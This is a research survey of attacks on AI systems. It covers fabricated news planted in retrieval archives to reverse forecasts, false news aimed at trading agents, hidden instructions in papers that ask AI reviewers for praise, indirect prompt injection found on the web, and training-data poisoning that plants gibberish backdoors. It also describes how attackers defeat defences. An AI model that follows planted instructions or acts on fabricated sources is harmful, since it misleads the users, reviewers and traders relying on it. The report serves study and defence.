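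Language models that were not under test wrote an article for each question. The researchers searched the web to make sure nobody had reported the invented event, and read every article themselves. The stock articles contained no price figure or forecast, so the forecasting model had to work out what the event meant for the shares. These articles also had to pass a screening test, which required another model to change its forecast in the intended direction after reading them. The results therefore describe only articles that passed, though a real attacker could screen articles the same way.

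The researchers tested five forecasting models. They used GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash in every experiment, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20 in some.

In the first test, Protocol A, the researchers put the article at the top of the material the model read. This skips the search, so it measures only acceptance. In Protocol B, they added the article to the archive and let the system search as usual, so the test also measures pickup. Neither test measures entry, because the researchers inserted the article themselves.

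Their main measure is reversal, the share of opposing forecasts that moved to the attacker's side:

Reversal = Pr[new forecast agrees with the attacker, given that the original opposed the attacker]

### How many forecasts changed sides

After reading the article, a simple single-model system reversed 82 per cent of its opposing stock forecasts and 74 per cent of its opposing prediction-market forecasts. Rates for individual models ranged from 75 to 97 per cent on stocks, where Grok 4.20 had the highest, and from 73 to 77 per cent on prediction markets. The reversal rate was 88 per cent for politics and 83 per cent for economic questions, but only 51 per cent for sports.

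Some forecasts change sides by chance. When the researchers repeated the stock questions without a planted article, 17 per cent of opposing forecasts changed sides, partly because many were so close to zero that a tiny change could reverse them. For prediction markets, the figure was 5 per cent.

The researchers also put a genuine article in the same position, to see whether any new article would have the same effect. The genuine article had about a third of the effect. It changed 22 per cent of stock decisions, compared with 64 per cent for the fabricated article, and 17 per cent of prediction-market decisions, compared with 52 per cent.

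Zhang and Stadie conclude that the effect comes from the fabricated claim, but their comparison doesn't separate falsity from relevance. Each fabricated article reported a major event that bore directly on the question, while the genuine articles were ones the system's search had passed over. A genuine report of a $2.5 billion fine might have moved the Disney forecast as much, and a good forecaster should react to such news.

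### Systems that search more find the article more often

Four of the five simple systems found the article on their own in only 2 to 4 per cent of runs on the stock questions. The fifth, a hybrid that combined keyword matching with a search by meaning, found it in 15 per cent.

The researchers also rebuilt two larger systems that rank near the top of ForecastBench. The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, has ten agents that search and forecast separately and a supervisor that reviews their work. Stadie is a co-author of its technical report. The Grok system, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averages eight separate forecasts. On stock questions, at least one AIA agent found the article in 88 per cent of runs, and at least one Grok forecaster did in 90 per cent.

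Agents that word their searches differently can find what a single search misses, and an attacker can exploit this by covering the same invented event from different angles. In a test on the hybrid system, four such articles raised the chance of retrieval from 25 to 59 per cent, while publishing eight copies of an article instead of one raised it only from 21 to 28 per cent.

These figures may not hold for the real products. Zhang and Stadie built their versions from published descriptions. Those versions searched a few thousand passages instead of the web and lacked the companies' own search and ranking software.

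As with the planted forum comments, multiplying the pickup rate by the reversal rate should give the success rate of the whole attack. For the AIA Forecaster on politics, this gives 0.98 × 0.63, or about 62 per cent, close to the measured rate of 63 per cent. On stocks, the same calculation gives 48 per cent, but only 33 per cent of opposing forecasts reversed.

| System and topic | Found the article | Reversed when given it | Product | Measured reversal |
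|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, politics | 98% | 63% | 62% | 63% |
| Grok system, politics | 97% | 77% | 75% | 74% |
| Hybrid single search, politics | 33% | 88% | 29% | 31% |
| AIA Forecaster, stocks | 88% | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Grok system, stocks | 90% | 93% | 84% | 41% |
| Hybrid single search, stocks | 17% | 80% | 14% | 33% |

The products are too high for the two large systems on stocks because the tests define exposure differently. A run counts as having found the article if at least one agent found it, whereas Protocol A gives it to every agent. If only two of ten agents read about Disney's fine, the average forecast may still be a rise. The calculation probably works for politics because more of the agents found the article there, though the paper doesn't report how many did.

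For the single search on stocks, the product is too low because it leaves out chance reversals. About 20 per cent of opposing forecasts changed sides even when the system hadn't found the article. Including these gives 0.17 × 0.80 + 0.83 × 0.20 ≈ 0.30, close to the measured 33 per cent. The AIA Forecaster also had a measured rate of 33 per cent, but the article caused most of its reversals.

### Why the models couldn't detect the fabrication

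A model can't check an event that happened after its training data ends unless it can look the event up. Zhang and Stadie showed four of the models one passage at a time and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98 per cent of the fabricated articles, but also 46 per cent of the genuine passages. At these rates, if one article in a hundred were fabricated, about 98 of every 100 flagged articles would be genuine.

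The models could still pick out the most suspicious passage. When the researchers told them that exactly one of five was fabricated, they chose correctly 94 per cent of the time, but nobody can give a working system that hint. The researchers did not try a filter that runs its own searches. An agent that could look for the fine on the FTC's website would have a much better test.

The models also did not often raise doubts while forecasting. In the single-search system, 95 per cent of the written explanations gave the invented event as a reason for the forecast, and only 6 per cent questioned whether it was real. The AIA supervisor raised doubts more often, noting in 29 per cent of attacked runs that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage.

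Those doubts seldom affected the result, because the supervisor's forecast replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high. The supervisor's forecast replaced the average in 10 of 300 runs under Protocol A and in 15 of 180 runs when the system did its own searching. In 11 of those 15, the supervisor moved the forecast towards the article. Zhang and Stadie suggest a rule that gives less weight to events with a single source. The rule would use doubts that the supervisor already records, but it would also discount genuine scoops, which usually begin with one outlet.

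### Accuracy, and two articles that disagree

The attack barely changed the average accuracy of the stock forecasts. They got the direction right 48 per cent of the time without the fabricated article and 52 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But accuracy fell from 50 to 15 per cent when the article implied the wrong direction, and rose from 46 to 86 per cent when it implied the right one. The articles happened to be right on 96 of the 183 questions, so the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

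Someone who monitored only average accuracy would miss the attack, even though the attacker was now choosing most of the forecasts. The attack didn't show up in average accuracy because the original forecasts were no better than a coin toss. A forecaster that had been right 70 per cent of the time would have become noticeably less accurate by following an attacker who was right half the time.

The researchers also tested whether two articles that pointed in opposite directions would make a forecaster too unsure to be useful. The share of forecasts on these 41 questions that were too close to zero to act on fell from 68 per cent without either article to 31 per cent with both. The forecasts agreed with the main article 44 per cent of the time, down from 86 per cent when it appeared alone, so the attacker lost control of the forecasts' direction without making the system cautious.

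One article about Texas Instruments reported an $18.5 billion supply deal with Apple, and the other reported a $2.3 billion antitrust lawsuit. The model forecast a 4 per cent rise when the deal was listed first and a 6.5 per cent fall when the lawsuit was listed first. This example is extreme, and on average the articles' content mattered more than their order.

The written explanations mentioned the conflict 83 per cent of the time, but none of the 614 expressed doubt about the direction. The instructions may have contributed to this by requiring a single number and not allowing refusals, so the model could express doubt in its forecast only by predicting a small move. Asking for a range of likely returns might have revealed more uncertainty.

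### Two defences and their costs

Passage filtering uses the forecasting model to check each retrieved passage, then drops those it flags as fabricated. This cut reversals from 74 to 23 per cent. Partitioned retrieval splits the archive into eight parts, makes a forecast from each and reports the median, so a single article can affect only one of the eight forecasts. This cut reversals from 82 to 14 per cent. Both results are close to the rates at which forecasts reversed by chance.

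An attacker can get past either defence with a small change. Partitioning is weaker when the attacker plants several versions of the same story, since they can end up in different parts of the archive. Four versions raised reversals from 15 to 38 per cent. The filter removed nearly all wholly invented articles but only 35 per cent of genuine articles with one altered fact. These altered articles were less persuasive, reversing only 32 per cent of opposing forecasts, but filtering did not lower that rate.

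Together, the defences stopped both methods when the attacker published four articles. Four invented articles reversed 11 per cent of opposing forecasts and four altered ones reversed 7 per cent, while simply rerunning the undefended system reversed 9 per cent. Sixteen altered copies reversed 18 per cent. This counted as beating the defence under a rule the researchers had set beforehand, but the test used only 42 questions, so the difference between 18 and 9 per cent could be chance.

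Even with no attack, the combined defence discarded 39 per cent of the genuine passages it read and changed 29 per cent of decisions, whereas a plain re-run changed 9 per cent. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62 to 76 per cent. Each forecast needed 48 model calls, 40 of them to judge passages. The researchers found no clear loss of accuracy, but the forecasts were already close to a coin toss, so they had little accuracy to lose.

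A company can divide up an archive it owns, but a system that searches the open web does not control the search index. Such a system could perhaps give each agent a separate group of websites, but Zhang and Stadie did not test this.

### Smaller models and a larger archive

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, studied the same kind of attacker two months earlier. They used 500 ForecastBench questions, 17.4 million articles from Common Crawl's news collection, and open models much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. One planted article moved 56 per cent of opposing forecasts across the 50 per cent line, and ten moved 89 per cent. About 12 per cent crossed that line by chance.

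Even in this much larger archive, the forecasters' searches found 84 per cent of the planted articles when there were five per question. This suggests that small archives alone don't explain the high retrieval rates in Zhang and Stadie's study, although Lu and Zhang's articles could be very direct. One article, meant to influence a question about whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would be insolvent in 2025, reported that Tether had filed for bankruptcy. Five such articles raised the forecast from 15 to 95 per cent.

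In this study, the attack was sometimes visible in accuracy scores. Lu and Zhang used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. When the articles were written to oppose each original forecast, the best forecaster's score worsened from 0.184 to 0.372. When they were all written to support "no", the score improved slightly, to 0.177, because 85 per cent of the questions resolved that way.

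The publisher's name made almost no difference to the forecasts. The average forecast moved by 0.215 when the articles carried the name of a major news agency and by 0.212 when they carried that of an obscure site. A list of approved publishers blocked the unknown sites but failed when the researchers relabelled the articles with approved names. Checking the web address would make relabelling harder, but a column like those in Bogus Bylines would come from a real outlet's address.

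### Planted news that moved real share prices

Lu and Zhang also added their articles directly to the archive, so neither study tested how an attacker would get an article published. Zhang and Stadie did not run a live test because it would have meant planting false financial news on the open web. Fraudsters have done this for profit, and their cases provide some of the missing evidence about how false news gets published and what effect it has.

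On 25 August 2000 the press release service Internet Wire distributed an announcement in the name of Emulex, a Californian maker of computer networking equipment. It falsely stated that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, was investigating Emulex's accounts and that the company's chief executive had resigned. Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old former employee of Internet Wire, had emailed the text to the service. He knew its procedures and claimed that its sales department had already reviewed the release, as Richtmyer reported in *FBI nabs Emulex suspect* (2000).

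Internet Wire issued the release at 9.30 a.m., and a news service ran a headline based on it at 10.13, according to the SEC (2000). In the next 16 minutes Emulex's share price fell by almost $61, temporarily cutting the company's value by $2.2 billion. The Nasdaq exchange then halted trading because Emulex had told it the release was false. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) records that the price dropped from $103.94 to $43 and closed that day at $105.75. Jakob made more than $241,000 and received 44 months in prison. The SEC dates the collapse from the headline, which ran 43 minutes after the release, so pickup by news organisations was probably crucial.

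Getting a false document into a trusted source was easier in the case of Avon, a cosmetics company. On 14 May 2015 a firm calling itself PTG Capital filed an offer on EDGAR, the SEC's public database, to buy Avon for $18.75 a share, when the shares were trading at about $6.50. Primack (2015), in *SEC enables Avon stock scam, and doesn’t seem to care*, explained that an outsider needed only an EDGAR username and password to file under Avon's name, and that the SEC did not verify them. A spokesman told him that EDGAR was "a repository for what is filed, not what is accurate".

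Avon's shares rose by 20 per cent, according to the SEC (2015), which accused a Bulgarian trader, Nedko Nedev, of making about $5,000 in extra profit. A court froze two accounts holding about $2 million. The SEC reported that prosecutors later brought criminal charges over the same scheme.

Journalists became suspicious of the Avon offer because they could find no trace of the buyer, and its law firm's phone numbers and addresses were false. The forecasting models in Zhang and Stadie's tests could not look outside the archive to make such checks.

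The frozen archives also contained no denials. Emulex got trading halted within an hour of the false release, and Avon denied the offer after about an hour and a half. Disney would probably deny a false report of a fine the same day, and a system that searched later might find the denial. The experiments therefore describe forecasts made before anyone has corrected the story. That period may be short, but most of the drop in Emulex's stock took only 16 minutes.

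### False news and automated trading

A false forecast affects the market only if it leads to trades, and trading programs can make those without waiting for a person, as some may have done after the false AP tweet of 2013. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, simulated a program that combined price forecasts with a language model's reading of the headlines. They altered real headlines in ways that readers couldn't see. In one test, they replaced letters in a company's name with lookalikes from another alphabet, so the program failed to match the headline to the stock. In the other, they added negative words that a web page would hide from human readers.

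Each attack affected one stock's headlines on one day of a 14-month simulation. The program's total return, normally 19.2 per cent, fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points in the first test and 3.2 in the second. The largest drop was 17.7 points, while one attack increased the return by 4.6. Missing one company's headlines for a single day is a small disturbance, so these results suggest the simulated program was very sensitive to small changes of any kind.

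*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the brokers Robinhood, Interactive Brokers and Public.com now let customers use AI agents to trade. Wang and Saxena tested invented news on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, the small model that also wrote the reports in the forum-comment experiment. Two short reports, one about an arrested chief executive and one about a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue, changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in every run. Removing a named source or a "breaking" label could reduce the attack's success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Signs of credibility within the text therefore strongly affected this agent's decisions, whereas the publisher's label had no effect on Lu and Zhang's forecasters.

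Wang and Saxena warn that one false post could push many agents into the same trade at once. Their experiment measured agents' decisions, not market prices, so the size of that effect is unknown. Other agents may also be harder to fool. Zhang and Stadie report that in *AutoRedTrader* (2026), a trading agent retrieved false news far more often than the news changed its decision.

In their main comparison, Wang and Saxena found that false news changed the agent's decision in 62 per cent of runs, compared with 14 per cent for planted text containing new instructions. The agent's task was to trade on news, so a report of an arrest fitted that task, unlike a command to abandon it. The comparison slightly understates the threat from instructions, because a quarter of them involved misusing tools that this agent didn't have. Excluding those instructions, the rate was 16 per cent.

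## Hidden instructions to AI reviewers in research papers

In Wang and Saxena's tests, false news changed a trading agent's decisions far more often than planted instructions did. Instructions can work better when an AI system's whole task is to judge the document containing them. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their own papers for AI reviewers to praise the work.

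### Eighteen papers on arXiv

Journals and conferences normally ask a few specialists to assess a paper before accepting it, a process called peer review. Many researchers also post their papers on arXiv, a public website for work that has not yet been reviewed. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) identified 17 arXiv papers, most of them in computer science, that contained hidden instructions. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University, the National University of Singapore and Columbia University in New York. The text was white or extremely small, so a person would probably miss it, but software that extracts the words from a file might still read it.

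The journal Nature found 18 such papers, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Nature's count of institutions is probably higher because it covered all the authors, not only the lead ones. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also counted 18. Ten asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention, which would have made the review look more balanced.

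Many of the instructions had identical wording, so authors were probably copying one another. The idea may have come from Jonathan Lorraine, a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia, who suggested it on social media in November 2024 to people receiving harsh AI-written reviews.

Lin found no examples on four other preprint sites or in published journal articles. He considered his count a lower bound, because authors could hide an instruction in the copy they sent to a conference and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

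### Traps for lazy reviewers

A Waseda professor who co-wrote one of the papers told Nikkei that the hidden text was a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI. An associate professor at KAIST, who co-wrote another of the papers, called the text inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

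The complaint about reviewers has some basis. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, cite an estimate that at least 15.8 per cent of 2024 reviews for ICLR, another large AI conference, were written with AI help. But those reviews were slightly more lenient than the others, and papers that received one had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers without one. Some authors surely got unfair AI reviews, but AI help seems to have favoured authors on average.

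Lin rejects the defence that the hidden instructions were traps for reviewers who used AI. A real trap, he argues, would ask for something that exposes the reviewer without helping the author, such as a review of a different paper, but all the instructions he found helped the author. An author who received a glowing review would also have had little reason to report the reviewer.

Conferences have mostly sided with Lin. ICLR's 2026 policy treats an author's hidden request for praise as attempted collusion and holds the reviewer responsible for whatever the AI system wrote. AISTATS, a statistics and AI conference, calls such requests misconduct. According to Nair, writing for the editing company Enago, ICML compared them to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer should refuse it. South Korean guidelines now ban hidden prompts, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend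 reads* (2026).

Authors withdrew several of the papers from conferences or asked arXiv to remove them. arXiv normally keeps every paper it has announced but can withdraw those that break its rules. The Decoder reported that arXiv has since introduced a one-year ban for authors who evidently did not check AI-written text in their papers, but that rule is not aimed at hidden instructions.

The practice has continued. In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a paper from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* over a hidden instruction, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026). Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reported that the publisher said the paper had breached its editorial policies. The five authors, from Northeast Forestry University in China, confirmed inserting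 the text, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found another hidden instruction in a paper on the preprint site SSRN, in tiny type that matched the colour of a graph. It asked for a balanced review that was favourable overall, which an editor might find less suspicious than pure praise. The journal version did not contain the text, so a search of published articles would have missed it.

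US court filings have also contained hidden instructions to AI systems. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a plaintiff without a lawyer had inserted them and, after being caught, had inserted more.

### Organisers hide instructions too

Conference organisers have used the same method to catch reviewers who break rules against using AI. At ICML 2026, some reviewers agreed to work without AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers chose two phrases at random for each paper, from a list of 170,000, and hid an instruction in the file to include both in the review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in its answer could submit the phrases without noticing.

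The organisers caught 506 people who had written 795 such reviews, about 1 per cent of all reviews. They rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. They calculated a 0.0001 chance of wrongly flagging even one review, and a person also checked every case.

Another AI conference, NeurIPS, hid instructions in its 2026 papers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, noticed the hidden text in one paper after converting it to a different format. He rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the text, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organisers have been telling reviewers who notice the instructions not to penalise the authors, but they can't warn everyone without revealing the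 trap.

In ICML's tests, most models followed the organisers' instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. In an earlier experiment that Wang, Li and colleagues describe, AI reviews included a randomly chosen citation 98.6 per cent of the time. Lin gives the same figure as evidence that hidden instructions can be highly effective, but the figure doesn't measure how often models will praise a bad paper, because a model can add a harmless citation and still write an honest review.

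### Why a document can give orders

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing chatbot and other systems. The attacker only has to leave an instruction in a web page, email or file that the model reads while handling a user's request.

When a reviewer uploads a paper and asks a chatbot to assess it, the model receives the request and the paper's text as one continuous sequence. Markers show which part came from the user, but the model only learns through training to distinguish the parts, which isn't a guarantee, so it can still follow an instruction written in the paper.

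Databases had a similar weakness when programs mixed commands with text that visitors typed into web forms. Engineers fixed it by sending the two separately, so that the database never runs the visitor's text as a command. A language model can't treat the paper as inert text, because it has to interpret the sentences to review them.

The hidden text also has to reach the model. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found that ChatGPT and other tools that extract text directly from a PDF picked up white and tiny text, but Google's Gemini app did not, apparently because it read each page as an image. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that one AI review system usually cuts off the end of long papers, so it might never process an instruction hidden in the conclusion.

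### How much the instructions raise scores

Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. He either added a short request for high scores before the text of each paper, added a request for low scores there, or added nothing. The table shows, for six of the models, the share of ratings that were "borderline accept" or higher. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43 per cent of the time.

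| Model | No instruction | Request for high scores | Request for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

Several models approved nearly every paper even without a planted request, so asking for praise could hardly raise their approval rates. The requests for low scores are better evidence that an instruction could control the result. Llama barely reacted to either request, but probably because it was bad at following instructions in general rather than good at resisting planted ones. More than half of its ratings were not on the required scale.

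High starting scores may also explain why other early tests found small effects. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a simple instruction raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by about 0.35, to 7.21. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test of an instruction like those found in arXiv papers. The model gave both test papers an average of at least 8 without the instruction, and it still listed weaknesses when told not to. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

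Instructions refined against AI reviewers worked better. *SafeReview* (2026) reports that they raised the average rating from 5.72 to 7.33. The increase was 0.31 points for the most resistant reviewer and 4.26 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

Some newer models are much harder to influence. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a planted instruction raised GPT-5.4's score for 9.5 per cent of papers that had originally scored below 8, and lifted 1.8 per cent of them to 8 or above. The older GPT-4o-mini gave higher scores to 96 per cent of such papers from one conference but only 26 per cent from another, so a result from a single set of papers can mislead. In tests on Gemini 3 Flash, the wording of the instruction had the largest effect, so a model that resists one wording may follow another.

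A low success rate gives less protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

Pr[at least one success in n attempts] = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because if an instruction fails once, an exact copy will probably fail on the same model. That lowers the chance, but an attacker who sees the result can improve the next version. Wang, Li and colleagues describe experiments in which attackers used an AI reviewer's scores to refine their instructions, and some of the refined versions also worked on other models. An author may get only one attempt at a conference but can test instructions on a commercial chatbot beforehand.

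These experiments measure whether the AI reviewer follows the hidden instruction, not whether the instruction affects publication. Wang, Li and colleagues found only limited evidence that manipulation had changed conferences' decisions. However, some conferences now officially use AI reviews. The 2026 AAAI conference added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, according to *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). Those AI reviews contained no scores, so a hidden instruction could influence only the comments.

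### Instructions compared with false claims

A researcher writing about brain scans has no honest reason to tell a reviewer what to conclude, so a person or a program can recognise a hidden instruction without knowing anything about the subject. Zhang and Stadie's fabricated news articles contained no such sign of deception, so detecting them required checking whether the events had happened.

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without giving it an instruction. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports an attack that rewords a paper's abstract without changing the science. The strongest version succeeded about 38 per cent of the time, and more than half the time when the AI reviewer had first recommended rejection. It took about five minutes and $1 per paper. The reworded abstract is hard to tell from ordinary editing, so a filter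 for hidden instructions would miss it.

An instruction can be more dangerous than a false claim when the AI system has tools. A false report that a supplier has gone bankrupt might lead an agent that already handles orders to cancel one. With a planted instruction, an attacker can try to give the agent an unrelated task, such as forwarding the user's email to a stranger. The security company Forcepoint pointed out that the possible damage grows with the agent's permissions, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

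### Instructions on the live web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl's October 2025 collection for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of planted instructions, then reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other search tools brought the total to 15,387. The true number is higher, because the search missed unfamiliar wording and most other languages.

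Most of these instructions had purposes other than spreading false information. The largest group, 8,894 instructions, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mainly by making them produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. Only 1,521 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, website or person, for example by demanding a good review or a citation, and 13 to extract secrets. Some had more than one purpose.

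In the Common Crawl sample, website owners put about four-fifths of the instructions on their own sites. Members of the public added only 1.8 per cent, through comments and similar features. The sample therefore provides little evidence of outsiders getting into trusted channels.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, giving each model every page in four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. Small models obeyed 8 per cent of the time when they received plain text, while closed commercial models obeyed in 5 of 800 runs across all formats. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as an attack but still followed it.

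Google ran its own search of Common Crawl and found mostly pranks, marketing and attempts to keep AI systems away. The number of cases it classed as malicious grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the increase may be from a very small base.

None of these surveys linked a planted instruction to a state influence operation. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought that identical wording on several sites pointed to organised tools. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, one website put instructions on 540 pages telling AI systems to treat it as the authority on a subject and distrust other sources. A propagandist could do the same, but every page with the text would be evidence of manipulation. The Pravda network has reached chatbots' answers through ordinary-looking articles.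 The surveys would have missed instructions on most social media, or on pages that show them only to AI agents.

### Defences

Journals can compare the text stored in a file with the text visible on the page, as Lin recommends. A large difference would expose white or tiny type. This check would miss an instruction in plain view, and other researchers have influenced AI reviewers by changing a paper's figures.

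Web pages present a similar problem. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed 3.9 per cent of instructions when given a page as plain text, but 1.1 per cent when given its code, which can show that a sentence is hidden. Converting a page to plain text can therefore remove a useful warning. But the code also made the input much longer, and about a fifth of those runs ended in errors, so part of the apparent improvement came from models failing to answer.

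Developers can also train a model to resist hidden instructions. *SafeReview* describes training an AI reviewer against progressively stronger attacks, which protected it better than training on a fixed set of attacks. Asking a model to look for hidden instructions takes less effort, but in one experiment this worked less well once the attacker adapted. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that indirect prompt injection needs continuing work rather than a single fix.

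Other defences are meant to limit the harm when some instructions get through. A developer can have one model read a stranger's web page and pass only a few fixed items, such as a date and a price, to a second model that can take actions. The second model never reads the stranger's sentences, so it can't follow orders in them, though it could still receive a false price. It also misses any important detail that doesn't fit the fixed items.

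Developers can also limit what an agent may do after reading outside material, for example by requiring the user's approval before it sends a file or spends money. Each approval takes time, and users who get too many requests may stop reading them. These limits protect an email agent better than an AI reviewer, because the email agent has to take a further step before it causes harm. A dishonest author needs only a favourable review, which the AI reviewer can write without any tools.

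## Planted documents in training data

A document in a model's training data can influence its answers for as long as people use the model, whereas an instruction hidden in a research paper can influence an AI reviewer only while the model is reading that paper. A DFRLab audit of Common Crawl, published in April 2026, concluded that propaganda had already compromised the data that language models learn from. The audit is good evidence that the archive contains propaganda and that one model memorised some of it. It did not test whether any model had come to treat the propaganda as true, but other researchers have run experiments on that.

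### From 37 pages to 40,000

Common Crawl held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site's operators make it easy to copy by publishing a sitemap, a list of page addresses that lets a crawler find articles without following links. Even so, the site was adding pages much faster than Common Crawl was archiving them.

A page in the archive may never reach a model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that developers generally train on a filtered version because the raw archive is full of duplicates, stray code and unwanted material such as hate speech. DFRLab therefore looked for traces of propaganda in a trained model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. This large model has been through only the first stage of training, so it continues whatever text it receives instead of answering like an assistant.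 The researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article and compared its continuation with the original. A long, close match is hard to explain unless the text was in its training data.

The model completed a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word. The article, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year, repeated a Kremlin falsehood about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model also reproduced a press release in which CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, promoted a documentary about the Iraq War.

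DFRLab found no articles in the training data from Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of the operation's sites. It also found none from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Glassbridge's pages use JavaScript, code that a browser has to run before the article appears. Common Crawl's program doesn't run it, so the archived pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text. The program could capture the CGTN press release because Glassbridge's sites publish press releases as ordinary text.

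This test could not cover the Pravda network, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab found Pravda pages in an archive that developers use, and text from RT and CGTN in a model, but it did not find Pravda text in any model.

The Doppelgänger result is also hard to interpret, because Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears repeatedly in their training data, and the RT article had many archived copies.

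### A tiny share of the web

Each monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages. If a single crawl had contained all 40,000 Pravda pages, their share would have been:

40,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000 = 0.00002, or 0.002 per cent

The real share is probably lower, because the pages built up over many crawls and the whole archive has more than 300 billion pages. But the count covers only the English-language site.

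Russia's official media have a much larger presence than Pravda. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted 8.26 million English-language pages from Russian state outlets that had passed the quality filters for FineWeb, a model-training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. That is about 200 times DFRLab's figure for Pravda, although it covers twelve years and can count the same page once for each crawl that collected it.

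State media supply a much larger share of pages in languages with little text online. State media from all countries supplied at most 0.6 per cent of English pages in any period, but 7.8 per cent of Belarusian pages and 17.8 per cent of Uyghur ones. In both Belarusian and Uyghur, more than half of the state media pages came from outlets under government editorial control.

### What 250 documents can do

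DFRLab called the 40,000 pages "paltry" compared with the billions in the archive, but still expected them to skew future models' answers. It cited *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, each containing ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. They wanted the model to have a backdoor, a hidden response that would make it write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt but behave normally otherwise.

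The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage, which would make large models very hard to poison.

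One likely reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples. Another is that the clean documents did not contain the trigger, so adding more of them gave the model no conflicting examples of it.

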